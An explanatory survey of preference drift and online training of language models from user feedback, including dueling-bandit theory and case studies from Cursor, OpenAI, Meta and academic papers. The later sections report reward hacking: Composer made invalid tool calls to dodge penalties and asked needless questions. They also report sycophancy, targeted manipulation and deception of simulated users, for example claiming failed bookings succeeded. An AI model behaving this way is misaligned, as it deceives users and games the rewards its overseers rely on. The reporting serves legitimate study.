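A change of one point a day is fast, however. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Chen and colleagues analysed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 points a month, or about 0.06 points a day. If a pairwise preference changed at that rate, the best window would be about 20 days, the error would be 1.7 points, and a week's delay would add 0.4 points. Pairwise preferences may change more slowly than that, because the choice of winner was much more stable.

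Delay matters more after a sudden change. If support for A drops overnight from 80% to 30%, the windowed average ranks B first once 60% of the window lies after the change. That takes about two days with a three-day window and 18 days with a 30-day window.

The calculation also assumes that all 100 daily labels concern the same preference. If they cover 100 unrelated topics, each topic gets one label a day. If preferences drift by one point a day, the best window is then about two weeks and the error is about 20 points. A reward model can do better when topics are related, because a vote against emoji in advice about sleep is also evidence against emoji in advice about exercise.

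### A theory of changing preferences

The same trade-off appears in the theory of dueling bandits, where a learner must find the best of several options by comparing them in pairs. *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) extends this theory to preferences that change over time.

There are $K$ options and $T$ rounds. In each round $t$, the learner picks two options, $a_t$ and $b_t$, and finds out only which one wins. The chance that $a$ beats $b$ is $P_t(a,b)$, which may differ from one round to the next. Dynamic regret compares the learner's choices with the best option at that moment, $a_t^*$:

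$$\text{DR}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{P_t(a_t^*, a_t) + P_t(a_t^*, b_t) - 1}{2}$$

In the sleep example, B now beats A 70% of the time. A round that compares A with itself adds 0.2 to the regret, and a round that compares A with B adds 0.1. Comparing B with itself adds no regret but also gives no information, so a learner that always did this would never detect it if people went back to A.

A learner's measured loss can depend heavily on whether it is compared with the best fixed choice or with the best choice in each round. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) gives an example with two options, in which option 1 wins every comparison in the first half and option 2 wins every comparison in the second. A learner that always picks option 1 does about as well as any fixed choice. But compared with the best choice in each round, it loses half a point per round in the second half, or 250,000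 points over a million rounds.

No learner can keep dynamic regret low if preferences may reverse in every round, so the guarantees depend on how much preferences change. Saha and Gupta measure this in two ways. $S$ is the number of times the table of winning chances changes. $V$ is the sum of the largest changes in any entry of the table from each round to the next, which suits gradual drift. The following values are for $K = 10$ and $T = 1{,}000{,}000$, leaving out constants and logarithms.

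| Type of change | Bound on regret | Total | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 switches, number known in advance | $\sqrt{SKT}$ | 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 10 switches, number unknown | $S\sqrt{KT}$ | 31,600 | 0.032 |
| Gradual change with $V = 10$, known in advance | $V^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 46,400 | 0.046 |

A regret of 0.046 per round means the best current option would beat the ones the learner showed about 54.6% of the time on average.

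These numbers show how fast regret grows but don't predict its size. The full switching bound includes a factor of $\ln(KT/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. For $\delta = 0.01$, this factor is about 21. Applying it to the gradual case raises the bound above 500,000, the most regret a learner can have in a million rounds. Saha and Gupta found that regret in their simulations did grow at the predicted rates, and they prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can beat the $\sqrt{SKT}$ and $V^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ rates in the worst case.

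The proof for gradual change divides the rounds into blocks and treats preferences within each block as nearly fixed. Choosing the block length is like choosing a window, because short blocks make the learner start again too often and long blocks let preferences drift too far. At the best length, regret per round is proportional to $(KV/T)^{1/3}$. This is the same cube root as before, so making eight times as many comparisons with the same total change again halves the error.

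Their algorithm runs two copies of a learner, one for each side of the comparison. Each copy keeps a weight for every option and mostly picks options with high weights, but gives every option a small minimum chance of selection. When an option wins, the copy raises its weight. To cope with change, the copy also adds a small share of the total weight to every option's weight after each round. Without that share, an option that had lost for a long time would need a long run of wins to recover, even after people had come to prefer it.

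### When nobody knows how often preferences change

The best bounds in the table require the learner to know $S$ or $V$ in advance, which a developer wouldn't. Kleine Buening and Saha's algorithm, ANACONDA, doesn't need this information. It also ignores changes that leave the overall winner in place. The overall winner, or Condorcet winner, is the option that beats each of the others more than half the time.

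ANACONDA keeps a set of good options, compares random pairs from the set, and drops an option once it has lost by more than chance would explain. At random times it brings all the options back for a trial period, because one of the dropped options may have become the best. When no good options remain, it starts over. In the sleep example, it might drop the plain paragraph in spring, then find in an autumn trial that people now prefer it. During these trials, some users see answers that the learner currently rates as worse.

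ANACONDA's bound is $K\sqrt{(S^*+1)\,T}$ times a constant and the cube of a logarithm, where $S^*$ counts changes of the winner. With ten such changes, the main term is about 33,200, roughly three times the value for a learner that knows $S$. ANACONDA has the advantage when most changes happen lower in the ranking. If preferences among the losing options change 10,000 times but the winner changes once, $\sqrt{SKT}$ rises to 316,000, while ANACONDA's main term falls to 14,100.

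Some changes of winner hardly matter either. If two options are almost tied and keep swapping places, a learner can stay with either one and incur little regret. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, therefore count a shift only when no safe option remains. With $K$ options, one stops being safe when its regret over some stretch of $n$ rounds reaches $\sqrt{Kn}$. For ten options and 1,000 rounds, that threshold is a total regret of 100, or 0.1 per round.

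They prove that a learner can't always take advantage of this, even when there is an overall winner in every round. Their counterexample has three options and two states. Option 1 always beats option 3 in one state and always loses to it in the other, while option 2 nearly ties with both. A coin toss picks the state in each round, so every comparison looks like a fair coin toss to the learner. Option 2 is safe, but the learner can't identify it, because the results would look the same if options 1 and 2 had swapped roles. For any algorithm, some environment of this kind leads to regret of at least $T/8$, or 125,000 in a million rounds, although no significant shift ever happens.

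A company could face something similar if its comparisons came from two groups with opposite tastes and it didn't record each person's group.

Tracking becomes possible if preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality. Suppose that A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 65% of the time, margins of 10 and 15 points above even. The first condition requires A to beat C by at least the larger margin, and the second requires the margin to be at most the sum of the two, so A must beat C between 65% and 75% of the time. Under these conditions, Suk and Agarwal's algorithm achieves regret of about $\sqrt{KLT}$, where $L$ is the number of significant shifts, and it does not need $L$ as an input.

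Most RLHF assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which satisfies both conditions and, in this example, gives A a 73.6% chance of beating C. Significant shifts are therefore trackable under this model. However, real preferences are sometimes circular, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

### From ten options to a language model

The theory describes a learner that chooses from a short, fixed list of $K$ options. A language model has so many possible responses that $K$ becomes too large for any of these bounds to be useful. Training still works because the model generalises, so an update that makes one answer plainer also affects millions of similar answers. This helps when the change in taste is broad, but does harm when people want plain answers about sleep and still like emoji in birthday messages.

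The learners in these papers also receive no prompt. Saha and Gupta leave prompts, or contexts, and delayed feedback to future work. Their learner can switch to another option in the next round, whereas a language model changes only after training and a release.

The theory fits better when a developer uses it to choose among a fixed set of options, such as ten system prompts or ten finished versions of a model. An algorithm such as ANACONDA could keep testing them on users and switch when the winner changes, without any training, but it couldn't find a style that none of the ten offers.

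*Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) tries to apply dynamic regret to language models when a user's intent shifts during a long conversation. It compares the model at each turn with the best parameters for that turn, and uses the comparison to justify giving older turns less weight in DPO. But this kind of shift is visible in the conversation, so a well-trained model can respond to it without further training, whereas a drift in a whole population's taste may leave the prompt unchanged.

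### From weekly rounds to two-hour cycles

Xiong and colleagues report weekly labelling rounds for Claude and Llama 2, an early form of regular updating. Labels from a seven-day round are 3.5 days old on average when the round ends. Even if training took no time, they would be 10.5 days old by the end of the next round. At one point of drift a day, the model would lag by 3.5 to 10.5 points. Weekly labelling also doesn't imply weekly public releases.

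Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a much shorter cycle. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so the company gets a lot of feedback without paying labellers. Jain says most other providers use static datasets or paid labellers and release a new model every few months.

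To illustrate the method, Jain uses a simple reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore gets a higher expected reward by making a suggestion when $p$ is above 25% and by making none when $p$ is below 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

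Suppose programmers accept a certain kind of suggestion 40% of the time, until a new coding convention reduces that to 15%. The expected value of this reward falls from +0.15 to −0.10, and training makes the suggestion less common. Bringing a suggestion back is harder, because the model gets no feedback on suggestions it has stopped making. If the old convention returns, the model can learn this only from the rare occasions when it still makes the suggestion, much as ANACONDA depends on trials of dropped options.

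The 25% threshold doesn't adapt by itself. If programmers became less tolerant of interruptions, the company would have to notice and change the numbers in the reward.

Cursor trains its Tab model with policy gradients, which need responses from the current policy, so it has to release each new version and collect data from it before the next update. This took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025. If drift is one point a day, a two-hour delay adds less than a tenth of a point.

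The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) and rejected fewer. The comparison doesn't show how much of this came from fresh feedback. To measure that, Cursor would need to have trained a second model with the same reward on older data.

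### An agent that learns from its users

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, carries out longer tasks, such as reading files, running commands and editing several parts of a project. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post from March 2026, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. The current version works with users, who generate billions of tokens of interaction.
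2. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Training updates the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to catch serious regressions.
5. If the results are good, the company releases it and the cycle starts again.

Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the user who directs the agent, and that learning from real users avoids the errors introduced by simulating them.

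Online training also covers the software versions people currently use. If Composer writes `sales.append(new)` in a project that uses pandas 2.0, the code fails and the user will probably replace it. In a project that still uses pandas 1.3, the same line works and may stay. Nobody has to build a container for either version, and each version influences training in proportion to how many users have it.

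In an A/B test comparing versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. The company reported these figures itself, without error bars or sample sizes.

Changes this small take a lot of traffic to detect. If 10% of conversations contained a dissatisfied message, a relative drop of 3.13% would lower the share to 9.69%. Each version would need about 70,000 conversations before the difference reached two standard errors. A company with a few thousand users could copy the five-hour cycle, but most of what it measured in that time would be noise.

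Jackson and colleagues also found the training signal noisy and needed large batches to make progress. They keep the cycle short so that almost all the data is on-policy, because they expect older responses to make training harder and over-optimisation more likely. Reward hacking still occurred with the short cycle, and they had to correct it by changing how they computed the reward.

The delay in feedback may soon matter more than training time. Users currently respond within about an hour when Composer suggests an edit. As agents take on longer tasks, users may check in only every few hours or less often. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be rarer but clearer, since users will judge a finished result rather than a single edit.

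### Imposed changes in a small scorer

Cursor's figures don't isolate the effect of a change in preferences. *ARF-RLHF* (Zhang, 2025) introduced such changes deliberately. Its system, adaptive reward-following (ARF), uses a user's next message to estimate whether the previous answer satisfied them, then trains a scorer to predict that satisfaction from the prompt and answer. The model that makes these estimates was right in 70% to 76% of cases on five sentiment datasets, so the scorer's training data contains considerable noise from the start.

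Every 500 steps, Zhang introduced training data with a new bias, moving from general instructions to school maths, then to common-sense questions and conversation. As Zhang added later biases, the earliest ones received negative feedback. The scorer followed these changes, but the test did not include a language model.

The system also stores old examples and updates their scores. Without this rescoring, scores rose by 7.8% for the general instructions, after the feedback on them had turned negative, and by 3.7% for the maths data. With rescoring, they fell by 9.4% and 0.5% respectively. New feedback was therefore not enough for the system to follow the change while the stored scores still reflected the old preferences.

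The rescoring rule mixes the new score with the old one, and gives the new score less weight the more the two disagree. Suppose a stored answer has an 80% chance of being rated good and a 10% chance of being rated bad, and the updated scorer reverses these figures. With a sensitivity setting of 6, in the middle of Zhang's recommended range, the new score gets a weight of only 19%, and the combined estimate still gives the answer a 67% chance of being rated good. This limits the effect of a single wrong score, but it also means the rule adjusts most slowly when preferences have changed most.

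Another experiment measured how much the scorer forgets. When it trained only on new maths feedback, its accuracy on that feedback rose from 53.5% to 60.6%, but its accuracy on a general satisfaction dataset fell from 73.8% to 59.3%. Replaying older general data in about half of the training steps reduced this forgetting, but the scorer also improved less on the new feedback. Its accuracy was 70.9% on the general dataset and 56.4% on the maths feedback.

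Zhang also trained language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and reports average improvements of 3.3% over PPO and 7.6% over DPO. Those comparisons contained no drift and used an automatic scorer instead of human judges, so they don't show that the language models can follow a change.

### Old complaints and new answers

Users often show dissatisfaction without being asked, by correcting the model or repeating a request. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses these signals for training. The name stands for dissatisfaction-refined iterative preference training and does not refer to preference drift. In the paper's main dataset of 88,920 conversations with ChatGPT, 12% contained signs of dissatisfaction and 5% signs of satisfaction.

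In each DRIFT pair, the rejected response is the logged answer that a user complained about. The current policy generates the preferred response when it is given the complaint and an instruction to improve. DPO then trains the policy on these pairs, and the updated policy generates new preferred responses in the next round.

Wang and colleagues compared DRIFT with two other methods by training Qwen2.5-7B on about 4,000 examples. SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) treats logged satisfactory answers as the preferred ones. The table shows scores after two rounds of training on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users.

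| Method | Preferred response | Rejected response | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 48.7 |
| SPIN | Logged | New | 37.9 |
| Iterative DPO | New | New | 48.9 |
| DRIFT | New | Logged | 51.1 |

Partly renewed data can do better or worse than fully renewed data, depending on which response in each pair is new. SPIN pulls the policy towards a fixed set of answers and away from its own, even when its own are better. In iterative DPO, the two new responses can become so similar that the pair contains little information. DRIFT avoids both problems by keeping the bad example fixed while the good one improves with the policy. With the full set of about 11,000 complaints and more rounds, DRIFT's score peaked at 52.5 in the fourth round and fell to 51.2 in the fifth.

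DRIFT treats the new response as better without checking that it is, so if the policy repeats the mistake that the user complained about, training can reinforce it. WildBench draws its requests from the same collection of conversations as the training data, so DRIFT may do less well on other kinds of request.

DRIFT's log is fixed, so the method combines new responses with old feedback. If users once complained that answers were too short and later came to prefer short ones, training on the old complaints would keep pushing the policy towards longer answers. A developer could replace the log with recent complaints every week, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

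### The comparison that these studies leave out

None of these studies trains the same language model offline and online while a real group of people changes its preferences. DigiRL comes closest for websites by comparing a frozen phone agent with an updated one, but the updated agent also had more training.

A fair test would start with timestamped labels and four copies of one model, and give each copy the same number of updates. The first copy would use NS-DPO on the labels available at the start. The second would sample new answers but keep the original reward model. The third would learn from new labels on the stored answers, and the fourth from new labels on its own new answers. Current users would then compare the four copies' answers. The gap between the second and fourth copies would show how much fresh feedback adds to online sampling, and the gap between the third and fourth would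 show how much new answers add to fresh feedback.

Such a test would have to follow the same people for months. *Moral Change or Noise?* notes that much research on aligning models with moral preferences relies on a single session with each person, which can't show whether their views later change. If a preference changed as fast as the "both are bad" votes, it would move by about ten points in six months. Detecting a shift of that size in one preference near an even split takes only about 200 independent judgements at the start and another 200 at the end, so the main obstacle is having to wait six months.

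## When does following user feedback make the model worse?

Tracking the same people for six months can show that their feedback has changed, but not why. Online training reacts the same way whether the people changed on their own, the model changed them, or the only change was in who votes or how the company records votes.

### One signal, several causes

Suppose users often ask a chatbot whether to send an angry email to their boss. An agreeable reply supports the plan, and a candid reply points out the risks. Last month, each kind of reply got a thumbs-up from 50% of voters. This month, the agreeable reply gets 60% and the candid one still gets 50%.

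Users' attitudes to bosses may have hardened for reasons unrelated to the model, or months of agreeable replies may have led users to expect support. But overall approval of the agreeable reply can also rise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose younger users approve of it 80% of the time and older users 40%. If a more visible feedback button in the phone app raises younger users' share of the votes from 25% to 50%, overall approval rises from 50% to 60%.

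If group $g$ casts a share $s_g$ of the votes and approves at a rate $a_g$, the developer measures

$$\bar a = \sum_g s_g\, a_g$$

A change of mind and the model's influence both alter $a_g$, while a change in who votes alters $s_g$. Training depends only on the total. Whatever the cause, if a thumbs-up earns a reward of 1, $\beta = 0.1$, and the reference policy gives both replies equally often, the best policy favours the agreeable reply by $e^{0.1/0.1}$, or about 2.7 to 1. If the model caused the change, this update also strengthens its influence, because users now see even more agreeable replies.

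Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. Conversations with this risk became more common, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released new models around then, but the increase took several months, so the releases alone can't explain it.

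Signs of vulnerability among users also became more common. The team couldn't tell whether people had more problems, people had become more willing to mention them, or more vulnerable people had started to vote. Better models alone might also produce the trend, because when basic mistakes become rarer, fewer people vote to complain about them and conversations about personal problems make up more of the sample.

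Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Training on these votes could reward disempowering behaviour, even though users might have liked a better answer if they had seen one.

Random assignment can show how the model itself affects users. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of Llama-3.1-70B that ranged from cold and formal to warm and "relationship-seeking". Participants talked to their version every weekday for four weeks. At first, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations grew in all groups, but faster with the relationship-seeking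 versions. Four weeks of use brought no measurable benefit to psychological or social health.

A dataset of first impressions would therefore overestimate how much people like a warm model in the long run. Fresh ratings would show its declining appeal. But neither would show people's growing attachment to it if they were asked only how engaging the conversation was.

### Whose preferences should count?

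When a model can change what people want, developers have to decide whether it should satisfy their earlier, current or later preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this choice by letting a person's reward function change over time. It defines influence as a difference between how the person's preferences develop and how they would have developed if the model had done nothing. This separates influence from natural drift in theory, but it requires knowing what would have happened without the model.

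Two of their eight candidate objectives are

$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}), \qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the model's action, $H$ is the number of steps, and $\theta_t$ describes the person's preferences at that step. The real-time objective scores each action by the person's preferences at that step, while the initial objective scores every action by the preferences the person started with.

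In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. He values the first one at $-100$, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at 100. Showing him three gives a real-time total of $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$. If leaving Bob alone is worth 0, the system therefore gains by making him easier to please.

Under the initial objective, the same three actions are worth −300, so the system leaves Bob alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences, the best policy keeps him that way and pulls him back if he begins to lose interest. Retraining the reward model may not help, because Bob would again ask for conspiracy theories. Judging by Bob's final preferences makes influence even more rewarding, because his initial objection no longer counts.

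Training a model only on people's immediate reactions doesn't solve the problem either. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the immediate reaction chooses it. Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight objectives either can reward influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the model must do nothing in some situations. Their examples are small and assume the preferences are known, so they prove that these failures can happen but not how often.

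### What models learned from simulated votes

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when training rewards approval that is easy to exploit. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The team then trained the policy on those votes with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that needs single ratings rather than paired comparisons.

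| Setting | What won approval | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | A user who took the step and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

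These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. They also appeared in the therapy setting when only 2% of the simulated users were easy to influence. The policy learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of users are vulnerable. They approve of harmful encouragement 90% of the time and good advice 30% of the time, while other users approve of harmful encouragement 10% of the time and good advice 70% of the time. A model that gives everyone good advice gets 69.2% approval. A model that gives harmful encouragement to vulnerable users and good advice to everyone else gets 70.4%. Training favours the second model, but a developer who watches the average sees a rise of just 1.2 percentage points.

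Neither main remedy worked reliably. Adding ordinary safety data hardly reduced harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when that data made up three quarters of the training set. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful often helped, but in the booking task the policy went from lying about bookings to steering users away from making them, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) often showed no change after training.

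No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. The results show what training can do if some users vote this way, but they don't measure how many real users do.

In later work, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain how a small bias in feedback grows. They show that optimisation initially increases agreement with users' beliefs if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than other replies. Suppose the reference policy agrees with a mistaken belief 40% of the time and the reward model scores every agreeing reply 0.2 points higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy agrees about 50% of the time. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing replies to prevent the increase (here, 0.2 points).

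RLHF may not be the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found sycophancy in models before any preference training and another that did not find it in OpenAI's base models.

Some users also reward bad behaviour on purpose. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user bypassed a model's safety rules and then praised it for answering. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that one ordinary user's votes can change a model's behaviour for everyone.

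### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thinks the votes probably contributed because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account measures how much of the sycophancy came from the votes.

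The warning signs before release were weak. Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the test results. The problem was clear by Sunday, 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

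This was a batch update, one of five major ones since May 2024, rather than continuous learning from users. OpenAI's training did generate new responses, but its explanation concerns the rewards those responses received. The case therefore shows the danger of training on user votes, not of online sampling. A stored dataset built from the same votes could teach a model the same preference for agreement.

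### Hearts and goodbyes

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model on a million past examples to predict whether a user of the company's chatbot would give a reply a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to return in the second week. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, using the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights for predicted hearts.

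| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Replies with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The results on hearts come from an A/B test with about a million prompts per version. Hearts are rare, and the 28% increase is from 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies. For the moderate version, the 95% interval runs from under 1% to about 19%.

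Replies became more cheerful, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when a user's message was unclear. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so past messages with "bye" were twice as likely to have one. The policy learned to say goodbye even when the chat wasn't ending.

The reward model had been tested beforehand on ten earlier models, and its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that users gave. But nobody had trained those models to score higher on it, so the test couldn't show which shortcuts models would learn from such training. Han and colleagues identified the goodbyes by reading replies, and say that manual reading doesn't scale.

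The experiment generated new responses but scored them with a model trained on old user reactions. Newer reactions might have corrected the goodbyes if users had stopped giving them hearts. But the aggressive version received the most hearts in the live test, so newer reactions could also have reinforced its overall behaviour.

### Broken tool calls and convenient questions

Jackson and colleagues describe two ways in which Cursor's Composer agent, which learns from live users, found rewards that the company hadn't intended.

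Cursor originally left invalid tool calls out of the training data, so training penalized failed attempts at a task but not invalid calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as negative examples. Similarly, leaving out answers that fail because of an outage is safe only if the model cannot cause the failure itself.

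In the other episode, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits. A bad edit could lower the reward and a clarifying question could not, so Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. The share of responses with edits fell steeply. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is unclear, but the reward favoured them even when the request was clear. The company noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

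Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live users but also harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. They write that each attempt with live users "essentially becomes a bug report", because those users still need their code to work.

User feedback can correct a problem only if users notice it and object, and their objections reach someone who can fix it. Programmers notice when an agent leaves a bug unfixed. But Cursor discarded the examples with broken tool calls, so a complaint about one could not lower Composer's reward. Cursor says it learned from a monitoring chart that Composer was asking too many questions.

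The argument is weaker when users like the behaviour or can't see the harm. Simulated travellers thanked the model for bookings that didn't exist. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations where users had apparently adopted false beliefs received more thumbs-ups than average. Ratings were lower when users had acted on the AI's advice and then expressed regret, so later feedback can help if people recognise the harm and report it. With GPT-4o, the problem hadn't shown up in the A/B test but became clear within days of real use. OpenAI's staff still had to interpret what they saw, because users' votes had helped to reward the behaviour.

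### What a fixed dataset protects against

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, explain why a system that learns its goal while pursuing it has a reason to influence the feedback it receives. In their example, a child asks a parent which career to aim for. Becoming a banker would bring a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor a reward of 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal with the higher reward by asking the mother, without learning anything about which career is right.

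A learning process is uninfluenceable if its goal depends only on facts outside the learner's control. A stored dataset meets this condition during a training run because the policy's outputs can't change votes that people have already cast.

A fixed dataset also lets developers read the examples before training, remove suspicious ones, and repeat the run. If a model becomes sycophantic, they can retrain it without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and compare the results. With a live system, they can save the logs, but the logs don't show how users would have reacted to a different model. Each version of the model affects the conversations that follow and may also affect the users.

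Even with this protection, training can amplify bias if the stored votes already favour responses that agree with the user. A policy can also exploit errors in a fixed reward model, as happened with Meta's goodbyes. Standard DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it still has the coverage problem.

Inspection doesn't always lead to a fix either. Meta's reward model gave low scores to justified refusals because users rarely give refusals a heart. Han and colleagues tried to filter out the harmful examples with a safety classifier, but this barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward. If developers build the next dataset from conversations with the current model, that model may have influenced the new votes.

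### Checks for a model that keeps changing

Online systems need other safeguards, such as the tests that Cursor runs before each release of Composer. These held-out evaluations work best when live votes don't determine their scores, but they cover only the problems that someone thought to test. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said it would block releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B results look good.

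Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a slow decline. If each release can score 1% lower than the last and still pass the test, 50 releases can reduce the score by about 40%. At one release every five hours, that would take around ten days. A comparison with a fixed older version would reveal the total loss.

A staged release limits how many people a bad update reaches. OpenAI already tested updates on a small group of users, and said it would sometimes add an earlier phase for volunteers. Small samples can still miss harm to a minority of users. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 100 conversations, each with a different user, has a 13% chance of including none of them. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting flagged outputs from the situations used in training, which general benchmarks may not cover. A developer can also sample more conversations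 about health, relationships and other personal matters.

Rolling back restores an earlier model, but it doesn't undo what users have come to believe or expect. Votes from the faulty period also remain in the logs, so the developer has to exclude or at least mark them before the next round of training.

To find out why feedback is changing, a developer can keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old model. If approval rises only among users of the updated model, the update is the likely cause, but perhaps only because its answers are better. To test whether the users themselves have changed, the developer can ask both groups to rate the same stored answers. A difference between the groups' ratings suggests that the new model has changed its users, while a similar change in both groups suggests that the cause is outside events or the older model both groups used. To check whether the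 mix of voters has changed, the developer can ask the same people in each round and compare their ratings with the public votes.

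## What does online training cost, and how fresh must the data be?

Keeping some users on an old model and questioning the same people again add to the cost of online training, but most of the cost comes earlier, when the model generates new data. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into generation, assessment and training. Offline DPO needs only the training stage, plus a comparison with the reference policy, because it uses stored responses and judgements.

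Online training has to generate responses and then score them, which can mean paying people, running a reward model, or starting a container and running code. If generation and training run on separate machines, the training machines have to send the updated weights to every generating machine. For a model with 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, each copy is 16 gigabytes.

Each version also needs tests before release, and these can take as much computing as the training. In the maths experiments in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026), one evaluation used 8,000 responses, 32 for each of 250 problems, which is as many as about 56 training updates used.

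### The arithmetic for one preference pair

For a policy with $P$ parameters, reading or writing one token takes about $2P$ operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about another $4P$ per token. If each of the two responses in a pair has $L$ tokens, an update therefore takes about $6P$ operations for each of the pair's $2L$ tokens. The reference policy never changes, so a pass through it takes only about $2P$ per token.

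| Step | Operations | Machine time if generation runs at a tenth of the efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Update the policy | $12PL$ | 12 |
| Run the reference policy | $4PL$ | 4 |
| **Offline DPO, total** | $16PL$ | 16 |
| Generate two responses | $4PL$ | 40 |
| Score them with a reward model of equal size | $4PL$ | 4 |
| **Online DPO, total** | $24PL$ | 60 |

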